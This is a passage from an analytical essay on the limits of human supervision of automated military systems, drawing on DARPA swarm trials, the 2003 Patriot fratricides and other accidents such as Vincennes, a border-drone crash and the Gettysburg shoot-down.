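The patterns in driving results carry over better than the numbers. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that simulators may give the wrong times but still show correctly what makes people faster or slower. Only five of the 129 studies they reviewed used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' review. How far such figures apply to ordinary drivers depends on who was driving and how ready they were.

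Some of the patterns should hold for anyone at a console. A second task slows people down, practice speeds them up, a few people take far longer than average, and people start acting before they fully understand the situation. Drivers also spend time moving their hands and feet, and Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching arm posture took longer than perceiving and processing the request. A drone operator would save some of that time because her controls are already in front of her, but she would probably need more time to understand the situation.

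A driver sits inside the vehicle, feels it swerve, sees the road directly and usually has years of driving practice. A drone operator sees a narrow picture through a link that may fail. Control of the drone may also have to pass from one piece of equipment to another, as it did before a drone crashed in 2006. Drivers rarely face anyone trying to deceive them, whereas an enemy can hide a launcher, imitate a civilian vehicle or time an attack for the handover.

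The NASA pilots were professionals at realistic consoles, so their times are a better guide. But in the full-length missions they met about eight other aircraft in 37 minutes, so they knew alerts would come. Also, no pilot of another aircraft was trying to mislead them. An operator judging a target after hours of quiet will probably need longer.

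## Field trials with real robots

The drone pilots in NASA's experiments worked at realistic consoles, but their aircraft were simulated. Real robots lose their radio links, block one another and run out of power, and the person in charge has to handle these problems during the mission. The most detailed evidence on how people cope comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities.

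In November 2021, two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, took their swarms to a final exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The exercise took place in a mock town about 300 metres across, with some 45 buildings. Janes reported beforehand that each team would try to have one operator control more than 200 robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker, who belonged to the Raytheon team, measured its commanders' workload and answered "Yes!"

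### Orders to groups

The commander worked in an upstairs room, out of sight of the swarm, and wore a virtual-reality headset. It showed a miniature model of the town, with icons for the robots and what they had found. To search a building, the commander pointed at it and chose "surveil". Software called the dispatcher then picked the nearest free robots with suitable cameras. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023), this order takes five drones, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each drone planned its own route, flew to the building and returned to the launch area.

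The team also wrote mission plans in advance, each grouping many such orders so the commander could start them all with one signal. On 16 November, the commander had 91 real robots and opened with a plan of only eight orders.

The numbers are so much higher than the 3 to 17 drones per person in Porat and colleagues' experiments because the commander gives orders to groups of robots. A group counts as one machine in the fan-out as long as none of its robots needs individual help. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

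### Estimating workload from body signals

Adams and colleagues estimated workload mainly from sensors. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Neural networks converted 30-second stretches of these signals into scores for mental effort, physical effort, listening and speaking. The fifth component, visual workload, required an eye tracker, which the commander couldn't wear with the headset. The researchers filled it in with an average from an older computer model of someone supervising a single large drone. Every five seconds, they combined the components:

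overall workload = 100 × (measured part + filled-in part) / 70.4

The highest value in the older model is 70.4. A result of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

The value the model fills in matters most near the overload threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the measured components contribute 30 and the model supplies 12 for vision. The result is 100 × 42/70.4 = 59.7, just below the threshold. If the commander's eyes were busier than the model's average and the true figure for vision was 14, the correct result would be 62.5, which is above the threshold, but the formula would still give 59.7. One of the commanders later said vision had contributed more to workload than any other component.

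The researchers also had to fill in missing speech scores in half of the sessions. The noise meter failed so often that they replaced most of its readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress may have pushed the estimates the other way by producing high scores for physical effort when the commander was hardly moving.

Changes in the estimates are more convincing than their absolute levels. On the last day, for example, one commander's estimate was low while the commander waited for a colleague to start the plan, and rose when the commander had to pick out individual robots.

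Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent, though the paper reports 3.2) counted as overload and none as underload. The table shows the results by session, with the two commanders labeled A and B.

| Session in November 2021 | Real robots assigned | Commander measured | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, four sessions in a hotel | 0 | A and B in turn | 3.9% |
| 12th | 55 | B | 3.3% |
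| 13th | 74 | A | 2.2% |
| 14th | 93 | A | 0.5% |
| 16th, with visitors watching | 91 | B | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday | 118, later 81 | B | 6.1% |
| 17th, afternoon | 31 | A | 0% |
| 18th, morning | 27 | B | 2.3% |
| 18th, afternoon, two commanders | 140 | A | 0% |

Overload varied more between the commanders than with the number of robots, and it did not rise steadily with that number. In the sessions with real robots, commander B was in overload 5.2 percent of the time and commander A 0.7 percent. B also had the two most difficult days, so the gap may be due as much to the days as to the commanders.

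Overload was also concentrated in certain periods, which the average does not show. For the first 35 minutes on the 16th, visitors were watching and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. Sixteen percent of the estimates in that period counted as overload, compared with 5 percent in the rest of the session. The longest spell of overload that day lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries. Eight of the 25-second decision windows in the wooded valley could open and close in that time.

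### How far the trial supports "Yes!"

Both commanders had been on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. They used its display for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do, and a soldier who had taken only a short course might manage far fewer robots.

The "100" in the title also needs qualifying. In the main sessions, a single commander had between 81 and 93 real robots, and virtual ones brought the total above 100. Virtual robots are easier to command because they can't block one another and always carry out their orders. The team had planned to use 118 real robots on the 17th, but network failures prevented it. In the session with 140 robots, two commanders divided the area between them. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that one operator had controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones,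 but none of the 14 sessions that Adams and colleagues list has those numbers.

Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for hostile fighters, civilians, explosives and clues, so the robots didn't have to recognize people or weapons. A robot's camera read the tag, software looked up what it meant, and an icon appeared on the commander's display. A correctly read tag left no doubt about what the object was. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the commander's workload might increase with a system that made more recognition errors or displayed confidence levels.

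The commanders also had no live video to compare with the icons. The team had tried video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. Leaving it out was sensible for directing a large swarm, but it meant the commanders depended entirely on the software to know what was there.

The commander didn't always decide which plans and tactics to issue. Sometimes another team member did, for example by naming a building to search. Commander A said there was no real way to change the structure of a plan when new threats appeared, so the commanders reacted by adding their own orders.

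Finishing the mission is weak evidence of effective oversight. Adams and colleagues measured workload, stress and fatigue, and none of these shows whether a commander would have caught a wrong identification or a bad order. A commander who accepted every icon without checking it would have had a lower workload and could have finished the mission just as well.

### Failures and the crew

Adams and colleagues give no overall failure rate but describe many failures. On the 16th, the plan was to launch all 91 real robots at once, and 74 took part in the first 35 minutes. In the last session, the two commanders deployed 110 of their 190 real and virtual robots. These figures don't measure breakdowns directly, since the commanders may not have given every robot an order.

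Crowding was one cause. Brown and Adams write that the robots' satellite positioning could be off by up to five metres, so the team parked them five metres apart, in a launch area that DARPA had deliberately kept small. A drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it looked for another route, which drained a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Brown and Adams also cite earlier research in which adding robots to a swarm raised its total output at first but eventually lowered it.

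On the 17th, the network failed repeatedly for the first hour and a half. The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came while the team was trying to get the system working, with no swarm of real robots in the air. When the drones launched, in strong wind, some of the older ones began falling almost at once. Colleagues asked the commander to recall them, but the display wasn't receiving the drones' positions, and the commander couldn't issue orders until that was fixed. About six minutes passed between the launch and the first attempt at a recall. In NASA's simulations, where the links worked, pilots needed 8 to 27 seconds to send a command.

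Commander A described another occasion when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old: "We were flying blind." With the same delay in the valley, the operator would see the scene as it was before their decision window opened.

Some failures also took away the advantage of group orders. When the dispatcher couldn't be trusted to choose robots, Commander A had to pick them one by one and felt "red lined". In one session, the dispatcher mixed real drones with virtual ones, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the crew. A person who can direct 90 robots through reliable software may be able to direct only a few when it fails, so a force that plans its staffing around the higher number will then be short of people.

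The crew did much of the work even when everything functioned. They set out the robots, swapped batteries, watched for accidents and ran the dispatcher. One of them had to walk through the launch area with a transmitter to "revive" drones that the exercise had counted as destroyed. Both commanders said that talking to other people added to their workload. An army would need fewer helpers, since some were there only for the experiment, but it would still need people to maintain and recharge the swarm.

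### One operator and 174 robots

The Northrop Grumman team reported that one operator controlled an even larger group, 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots, with a laptop and a mouse (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). The operator sketched areas and routes on a map and attached tactics to them. In one example, nine tactics were enough to send out every available robot.

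This operator had a separate commander, who watched the mission and decided what to do next. An engineer monitored the robots' condition, a field officer ran operations on the ground, and eight or nine others helped with logistics, deployment and safety. Including the operator, the team had 12 or 13 people, or about 14 robots per person. The ratio of 174 to 1 describes how many robots one person can send orders to when someone else makes the decisions.

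The mission was called an urban assault, but the team mostly did surveillance because the ground robots couldn't position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings. Its attempts to engage hostile targets often failed for similar reasons. Taranta and colleagues say the operator kept sufficient situation awareness, but they report no measurements of it or of workload, and they call for a full user study once better tactics are available. They attribute most of the difficulties to hardware and to too little automation, which left robots idle because the operator couldn't give them useful work. They expect better robots to solve this, but robots that could enter buildings and attack would also give the operator more decisions to make.

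The team's system also had a single point of failure, the program that turned sketches into robot tasks. If it stopped working, nobody could command the swarm.

One partner automated some of the crew's work by building a trailer that stored and charged drones and moved them to two launch pads on its roof. The trailer suited small numbers of drones flying in turn, but the pads would become congested if many had to launch together.

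### NATO's fifteen demonstrations

An earlier NATO research group, HFM-170, covered a much wider range of tasks than the two OFFSET teams, which both worked on the same scenario. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the group's report (Draper and van Breda, 2012), lists fifteen demonstrations from eight countries, many of them tests with real vehicles in the air, on land or on water. Sweden studied how one person switches between ground robots. Germany studied missions that combine piloted and unmanned aircraft, much like today's plans for uncrewed wingmen. In one of Canada's three demonstrations, several people controlled a single drone.

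The group met about every six months for three years, and members watched and criticized one another's systems. Such reviews are a good way to find design faults that a developer has stopped noticing, but they can't produce a common figure for how many vehicles one person can supervise, because each country did its own research with its own vehicles and tasks. Only one demonstration, by the Netherlands and the United States, was fully joint.

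Draper and van Breda expected future vehicles to make some decisions without the operator, who would then have to judge quickly whether those decisions were appropriate. They said this posed new challenges and that little was known about how to combine such autonomy with human decision-making.

### Directing movement and judging attacks

The OFFSET trials tested a different ability, directing the movement of many robots at once. One order can cover a large group because the robots are doing much the same thing, and a mistake usually wastes only time or a battery. On the 16th, the commander issued a single order meant for nearly sixty robots. If each robot had then found a different target, the commander could not have judged any of those targets when giving the order, because nobody had seen them yet.

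Even the simulated attacks at Fort Campbell mostly involved moving robots. A robot "neutralized" a hostile tag by getting within range of its short-range radio, and some tags required several robots at once. The commanders found this hard because they had to get ground robots into exactly the right position. They did not have to judge whether a target was hostile, because the tag already marked it as such.

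The Northrop Grumman team's results indicate how much judging a swarm's operator might have to do. In one run, 100 robots detected about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. Most objects in a town need no decision about force. But if one in ten were a possible target, and each took 25 seconds to judge, the operator would have 25 minutes of work in those 20 minutes, not counting time spent ordering robots to move. A larger swarm would find targets faster and make the backlog worse.

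A field trial could measure this second ability. The organizers could mislabel some of the tags, so that a civilian appeared on the display as a hostile fighter. They could then count how many of the resulting attacks the commander stopped in time, and how many justified attacks the commander called off. The commander would need independent evidence, such as live video, to check the labels against.

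## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Wrong labels of this kind led to the deaths of three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after reporting enemy missiles that didn't exist. Both were fratricides, attacks that hit one's own or allied forces.

Much of the public explanation comes from John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the shoot-downs at a general's request. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to take soldiers into account in the system's design, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent.

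That rate leaves out any false tracks that crews declined to engage, so it doesn't show how often they believed a false report. But it does show that errors can be rare per sortie and still make up a large share of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, says that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, while Patriot faced nine missiles. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, but two in eleven engagements is nearly one in five. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones.

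### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, which is called management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is called management by exception. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had authorized Safeguard to start, its computer controlled the battle. This made sense in a nuclear war, when waiting could be catastrophic and few friendly aircraft would be in the way. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and radar tracks are ambiguous. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued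 guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode.

Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because they had to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley says the steps of such an engagement are too complex and too fast for people to carry out themselves. He mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was pleased with Patriot after the war. It began to rely on the automatic mode and reduced the crews' training and experience.

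Hawley's main technical complaint is that the mode is mostly all or nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the software's reasoning during an engagement. For example, an operator might want to tell the software that a track is probably a returning aircraft and have it reweigh the evidence. If she can only let the engagement run or stop it, she has to be confident enough to overrule the whole system.

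### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet (5.5 kilometres) and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

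The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, appeared on their screen. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The software had classified the track by its flight profile and its lack of reply to an identification signal. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. None of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts was against a real anti-radiation missile.

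The identification system, called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), sends a coded query, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The aircraft might still have answered a simpler, unencrypted query, but the battery didn't have the codes for it. The battery's crew therefore got no reply, just as they would have from an enemy missile. The Defense Science Board says that the encrypted system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, so the lack of a reply was weaker evidence of an enemy than it must have seemed.

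The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognize the aircraft. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that the other Tornado's IFF was working. If the crew had known that the aircraft belonged to a pair, they would have had good reason to doubt the symbol.

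In training, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. According to the inquiry, if the crew that shot down the Tornado had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about a minute. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds, but in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the software had not classified the Tornado as one. The Cove puts three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. The British figure deserves the most weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. In NASA's simulations, remote pilots who had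 an early warning usually got a controller's approval in well under a minute. With a better link and a reason to ask, the Patriot crew might also have had time to ask someone.

The British summary says the crew launched the missile but doesn't name the operating mode. If a crew member authorized the shot, having a person in the loop did not protect the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules themselves were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

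### The launcher safeguard and the F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted an extra check before any launch. In Hawley's 2017 account, they kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The software could then select a target but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Radar interference produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who gave the batteries their orders from the battalion's command post, told them, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the software already had a target, so the first available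 launcher fired. Hawley says the director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Near the end of its flight, the missile turned on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

The safeguard was weak because firing now depended on an order that sounded like preparation. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been harmless. A person still had to act before Patriot could fire, as under management by consent, but the director didn't know that this act amounted to consent.

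Letting a weapon fire freely at only one type of target does not always protect aircraft. The batteries were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, but this didn't protect White because the false track was labeled a ballistic missile.

Central Command gave a different version, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and reported it to the command centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected what it took to be a missile and decided it was heading for the battery and the troops it protected. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

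Hawley says the director set off the launch by accident, but according to Central Command, several people considered the evidence, agreed and ordered the shot. If Central Command is right, another approval step would probably have changed nothing. The crews' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed if the same fault affected both radars, or if the second crew already knew what the first had reported. Central Command's summary doesn't explain what misled them.

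The two versions may describe the same order, since Hawley says telling the launchers to get ready was "tantamount to an order to engage". But they differ on whether the radar track was White's aircraft or nothing, and Hawley's own accounts are inconsistent. His 2007 report says the system misclassified the F/A-18. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), he writes that some units began to put their launchers on standby after both shoot-downs, not between them. The practice may have begun after the first and spread after the second. The account of the failed safeguard relies mainly on what one man published 14 years later. It is detailed and plausible, but the classified inquiry reports could contradict it.

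### The disputed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. The board thought the crew had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know how something ended overestimate how clear it was at the time. In his view, the crews in both shoot-downs had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

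The Washington Post reported that Central Command did not consider disciplinary action warranted. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

Hawley makes a good case that the order was an understandable mistake, since it sounded harmless and nobody had designed the system to make its effect obvious. His case is less complete on the failure to abort, because a crew can follow its training and still overlook a clear sign that something is wrong. The Army could have tested the board's claim by showing the same displays, at their original speed, to other crews who didn't know the outcome. If most of them had also failed to abort, a reprimand would have punished one officer for a mistake that most crews would have made.

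### Trust, training and supervision

Hawley began his study after Major General Michael Vane, in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared its crews to oversee it, and had failed to accept that supervising automation is a different job from controlling a weapon by hand.

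The training was inadequate in content as well as hours. Crews learned drills by rote and qualified by performing them correctly, so they got little practice at judging whether a track made sense. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information didn't reach the training courses. The Army's routine postings then moved people on before they became experts. The board of inquiry, which Hawley otherwise largely agreed with, said Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

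Hawley thinks this is how a crewed weapon becomes fully automated in practice. The law required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had defined the phrase clearly, and he says developers and users were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console. Like Bainbridge, he argues that more automation requires more expertise, because the operator has to understand both the battle and the software. He also doubts that better training would be enough, because he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

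Hawley has a stake in this explanation. He warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and he reports that a member of the investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But it wasn't published until 2005, two years after the shoot-downs, so the published version can't show exactly what he had predicted. He also says specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make much better than their number or timing. In his favour, he criticizes his own profession too. He found that about 20 years of official reviews of how soldiers worked with Patriot had never discussed the loss of effective human control.

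The Defense Science Board's findings provide better support because its task force finished work in June 2004, several months before Hawley's team presented its findings. The task force also concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, that crews had learned to trust the software, and that this suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, but it blamed poor identification and a lack of shared information as well. The British inquiry found eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's route, and said that the engagement would have been prevented if the Tornado's transponder had replied to the encrypted query. Poor supervision was therefore one of several causes.

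The automation also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine Iraqi missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. An army that banned the automatic mode would risk letting some missiles through.

### The four conditions of real oversight

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Missing. The crew lacked the wider air picture and couldn't tell a broken transponder from an enemy's silence | Missing. Operators believed in a missile that didn't exist, and in Hawley's version the director didn't realize that the order would fire |
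| Time | Probably enough to check if the crew had a minute, but not if they had ten seconds | Unclear. Neither Hawley nor The Washington Post gives the time between launch and impact |
| Ability | Inadequate. The crew were fully trained by the Army's standards but had not learned to identify false alarms | Probably inadequate, since Hawley describes the same training and the same trust in the system |
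| Power | Present. The crew could have held fire | Present, at least formally. The director could have withheld the order, and operators could abort the missile |

The lack of a veto was not the main problem in either case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have saved it by waiting, so their oversight was not nominal in the strict sense. But they had no good reason to wait. They thought a missile was about to hit them, and if they had been right, hesitating could have killed them.

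Asking that crew to approve the shot a second time would have added little, because they would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of a reply. They needed evidence that didn't depend on the software's classification, such as a report from air traffic controllers that two Tornados were coming in to land. In the F/A-18 case, the director also needed to know what the weapon was about to do, because an operator who is wrong about the system's mode can fire by mistake even after judging the target correctly.

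The two shoot-downs show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Investigators study the engagements that went wrong, and no one has published a comparable account of crews who saw a false missile and held fire. So no one can say how much the automatic mode raised the risk, or whether better-trained crews had avoided similar mistakes.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, responded to the second shoot-down by forbidding them to fire without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

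The Army later replaced the launcher safeguard with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. This corrects the fault in Hawley's version of the F/A-18 case, because bringing a launcher to ready would no longer cause it to fire. It would help much less with the failure Central Command described, in which everyone believed the aircraft was a missile and the people in the command centre wanted to shoot.

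Other changes were meant to give crews better information and more reason to question the system. The Army tested a fire coordination centre, similar to the command room on a Navy Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement. Trainers added situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that operators still didn't stay in their jobs long enough to become proficient.

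There is little public evidence that these changes prevent fratricide, and some evidence that the problem persisted. In a test of new software a few years after the war, Hawley's team found that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". He gives no numbers. The crews had been so poorly prepared that the test couldn't separate faults in the system from gaps in their training. His 2011 article quotes the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who said after another test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the test script.

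Hawley's team also tried a different kind of training, in which expert operators coached soldiers from a Patriot unit through deliberate practice (repeated work on difficult cases, with feedback). He says the results were positive, but again gives no figures. Units could later get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered the most important part.

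The British changes relied less on what a Patriot crew might notice. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. A pilot who knows her transponder has failed can follow the procedures for returning without one before a Patriot crew has to identify her aircraft.

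Patriot crews have since faced the kind of attack that Hawley thinks requires a high level of automation. 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’* reports that two batteries with about 44 soldiers defended Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025. Stopping such a salvo is strong evidence that Patriot works against missiles, but it does not show that crews have become better at sparing friendly aircraft, because Patriot also stopped missiles in 2003. Showing that would require evidence of what crews do when the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

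## Other accident investigations and rival explanations

In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, after misreading correct data on their screens, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 believed software that was wrong.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps the crew identify them and can fire missiles at them. When an Iranian airliner appeared on radar, the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Within about four minutes they decided to fire, and their two missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

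*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that the official investigation found Aegis had supplied accurate data, which showed the aircraft climbing. Kahn and colleagues also say that the system had identified the aircraft as civilian. On either account, the crew made the mistake. They had nearly ten times as long to decide as the 25 seconds available in the wooded valley, so lack of time alone doesn't explain it.

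The Navy and Congress blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that doesn't fit. The crew had reason to expect one because an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. Ding gives more weight to later studies that blame information overload and awkward displays.

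There are several explanations for why operators thought the climbing airliner was descending. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Someone may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude. According to a third reconstruction, by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis apparently gave the airliner's track a new number and reused the old one for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which was descending.

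The remedy depends on which account is right. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, told Ding that he had fought in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. This display would have helped with the first two mistakes. But if the track number had moved to another aircraft, the display would have shown a descent and made the crew more certain. In that case, the crew would have needed an alert that the number had changed.

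### The border drone near Nogales, 2006

A person can also take control in time and still lose the machine. On 25 April 2006, a US border agency Predator B drone crashed at night in a remote area near Nogales, Arizona, eight hours after take-off. Nobody on the ground was hurt, according to AeroSafety World (2007).

The drone's ground station had two almost identical consoles, according to FlightGlobal. Normally a pilot flew the drone from the first while a colleague ran the camera from the second. During the flight, the first console locked up and the pilot switched control to the second. According to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, a lever on the second console was typically in the middle position, but whoever flew from there had to push it forward to keep the engine running. The checklist required the pilot to match the controls before switching. He skipped that step because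 he was in a "hurry", he said in an interview quoted in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. When he switched consoles, the lever cut off the fuel.

FlightGlobal reported the preliminary findings as operator error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, also gave the skipped checklist as a probable cause, but it added others. The pilot had only 27 hours on this type of drone, and no instructor was in the control station, although the border agency had required one when it approved him to fly it. The NTSB also cited repeated console lockups that nobody had resolved and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures.

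Most of the takeover experiments would have stopped timing when the pilot gained control of the drone, but its engine was already losing fuel by then. A console that could not take control until its levers matched would have prevented this crash, even if the pilot was hurrying.

### A driver watching a film, 2016

Supervising an automated car resembles supervising a drone, although the driver sits inside the machine. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. According to Kahn and colleagues, investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

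They use the case to show how a user's knowledge affects automation bias, and recommend standards for what users must understand. But their own evidence suggests that understanding isn't enough. In the weeks before the crash, Tesla's president tested Autopilot and reported that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He did this after the system had performed almost flawlessly, though he knew it was "not a recommended use".

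The American road-safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. It concluded that the design did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It is unclear whether this works, and the regulator opened a new investigation four months later. The 2016 driver had already ignored alerts, so more alerts might not have saved him, though a lockout might have.

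### The Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had just attacked the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. The Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for one of those cruise missiles. The jet's two airmen ejected just before the ship's missile hit. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

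The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The ship's IFF system, which identifies friendly aircraft, had been failing intermittently for weeks, and so had Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. They saw the jets as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they didn't realize that the lack of a friendly reply was only weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

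Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not taken part in planning that day's attack.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They found that he had low situation awareness and that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. But they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, staying silent and relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

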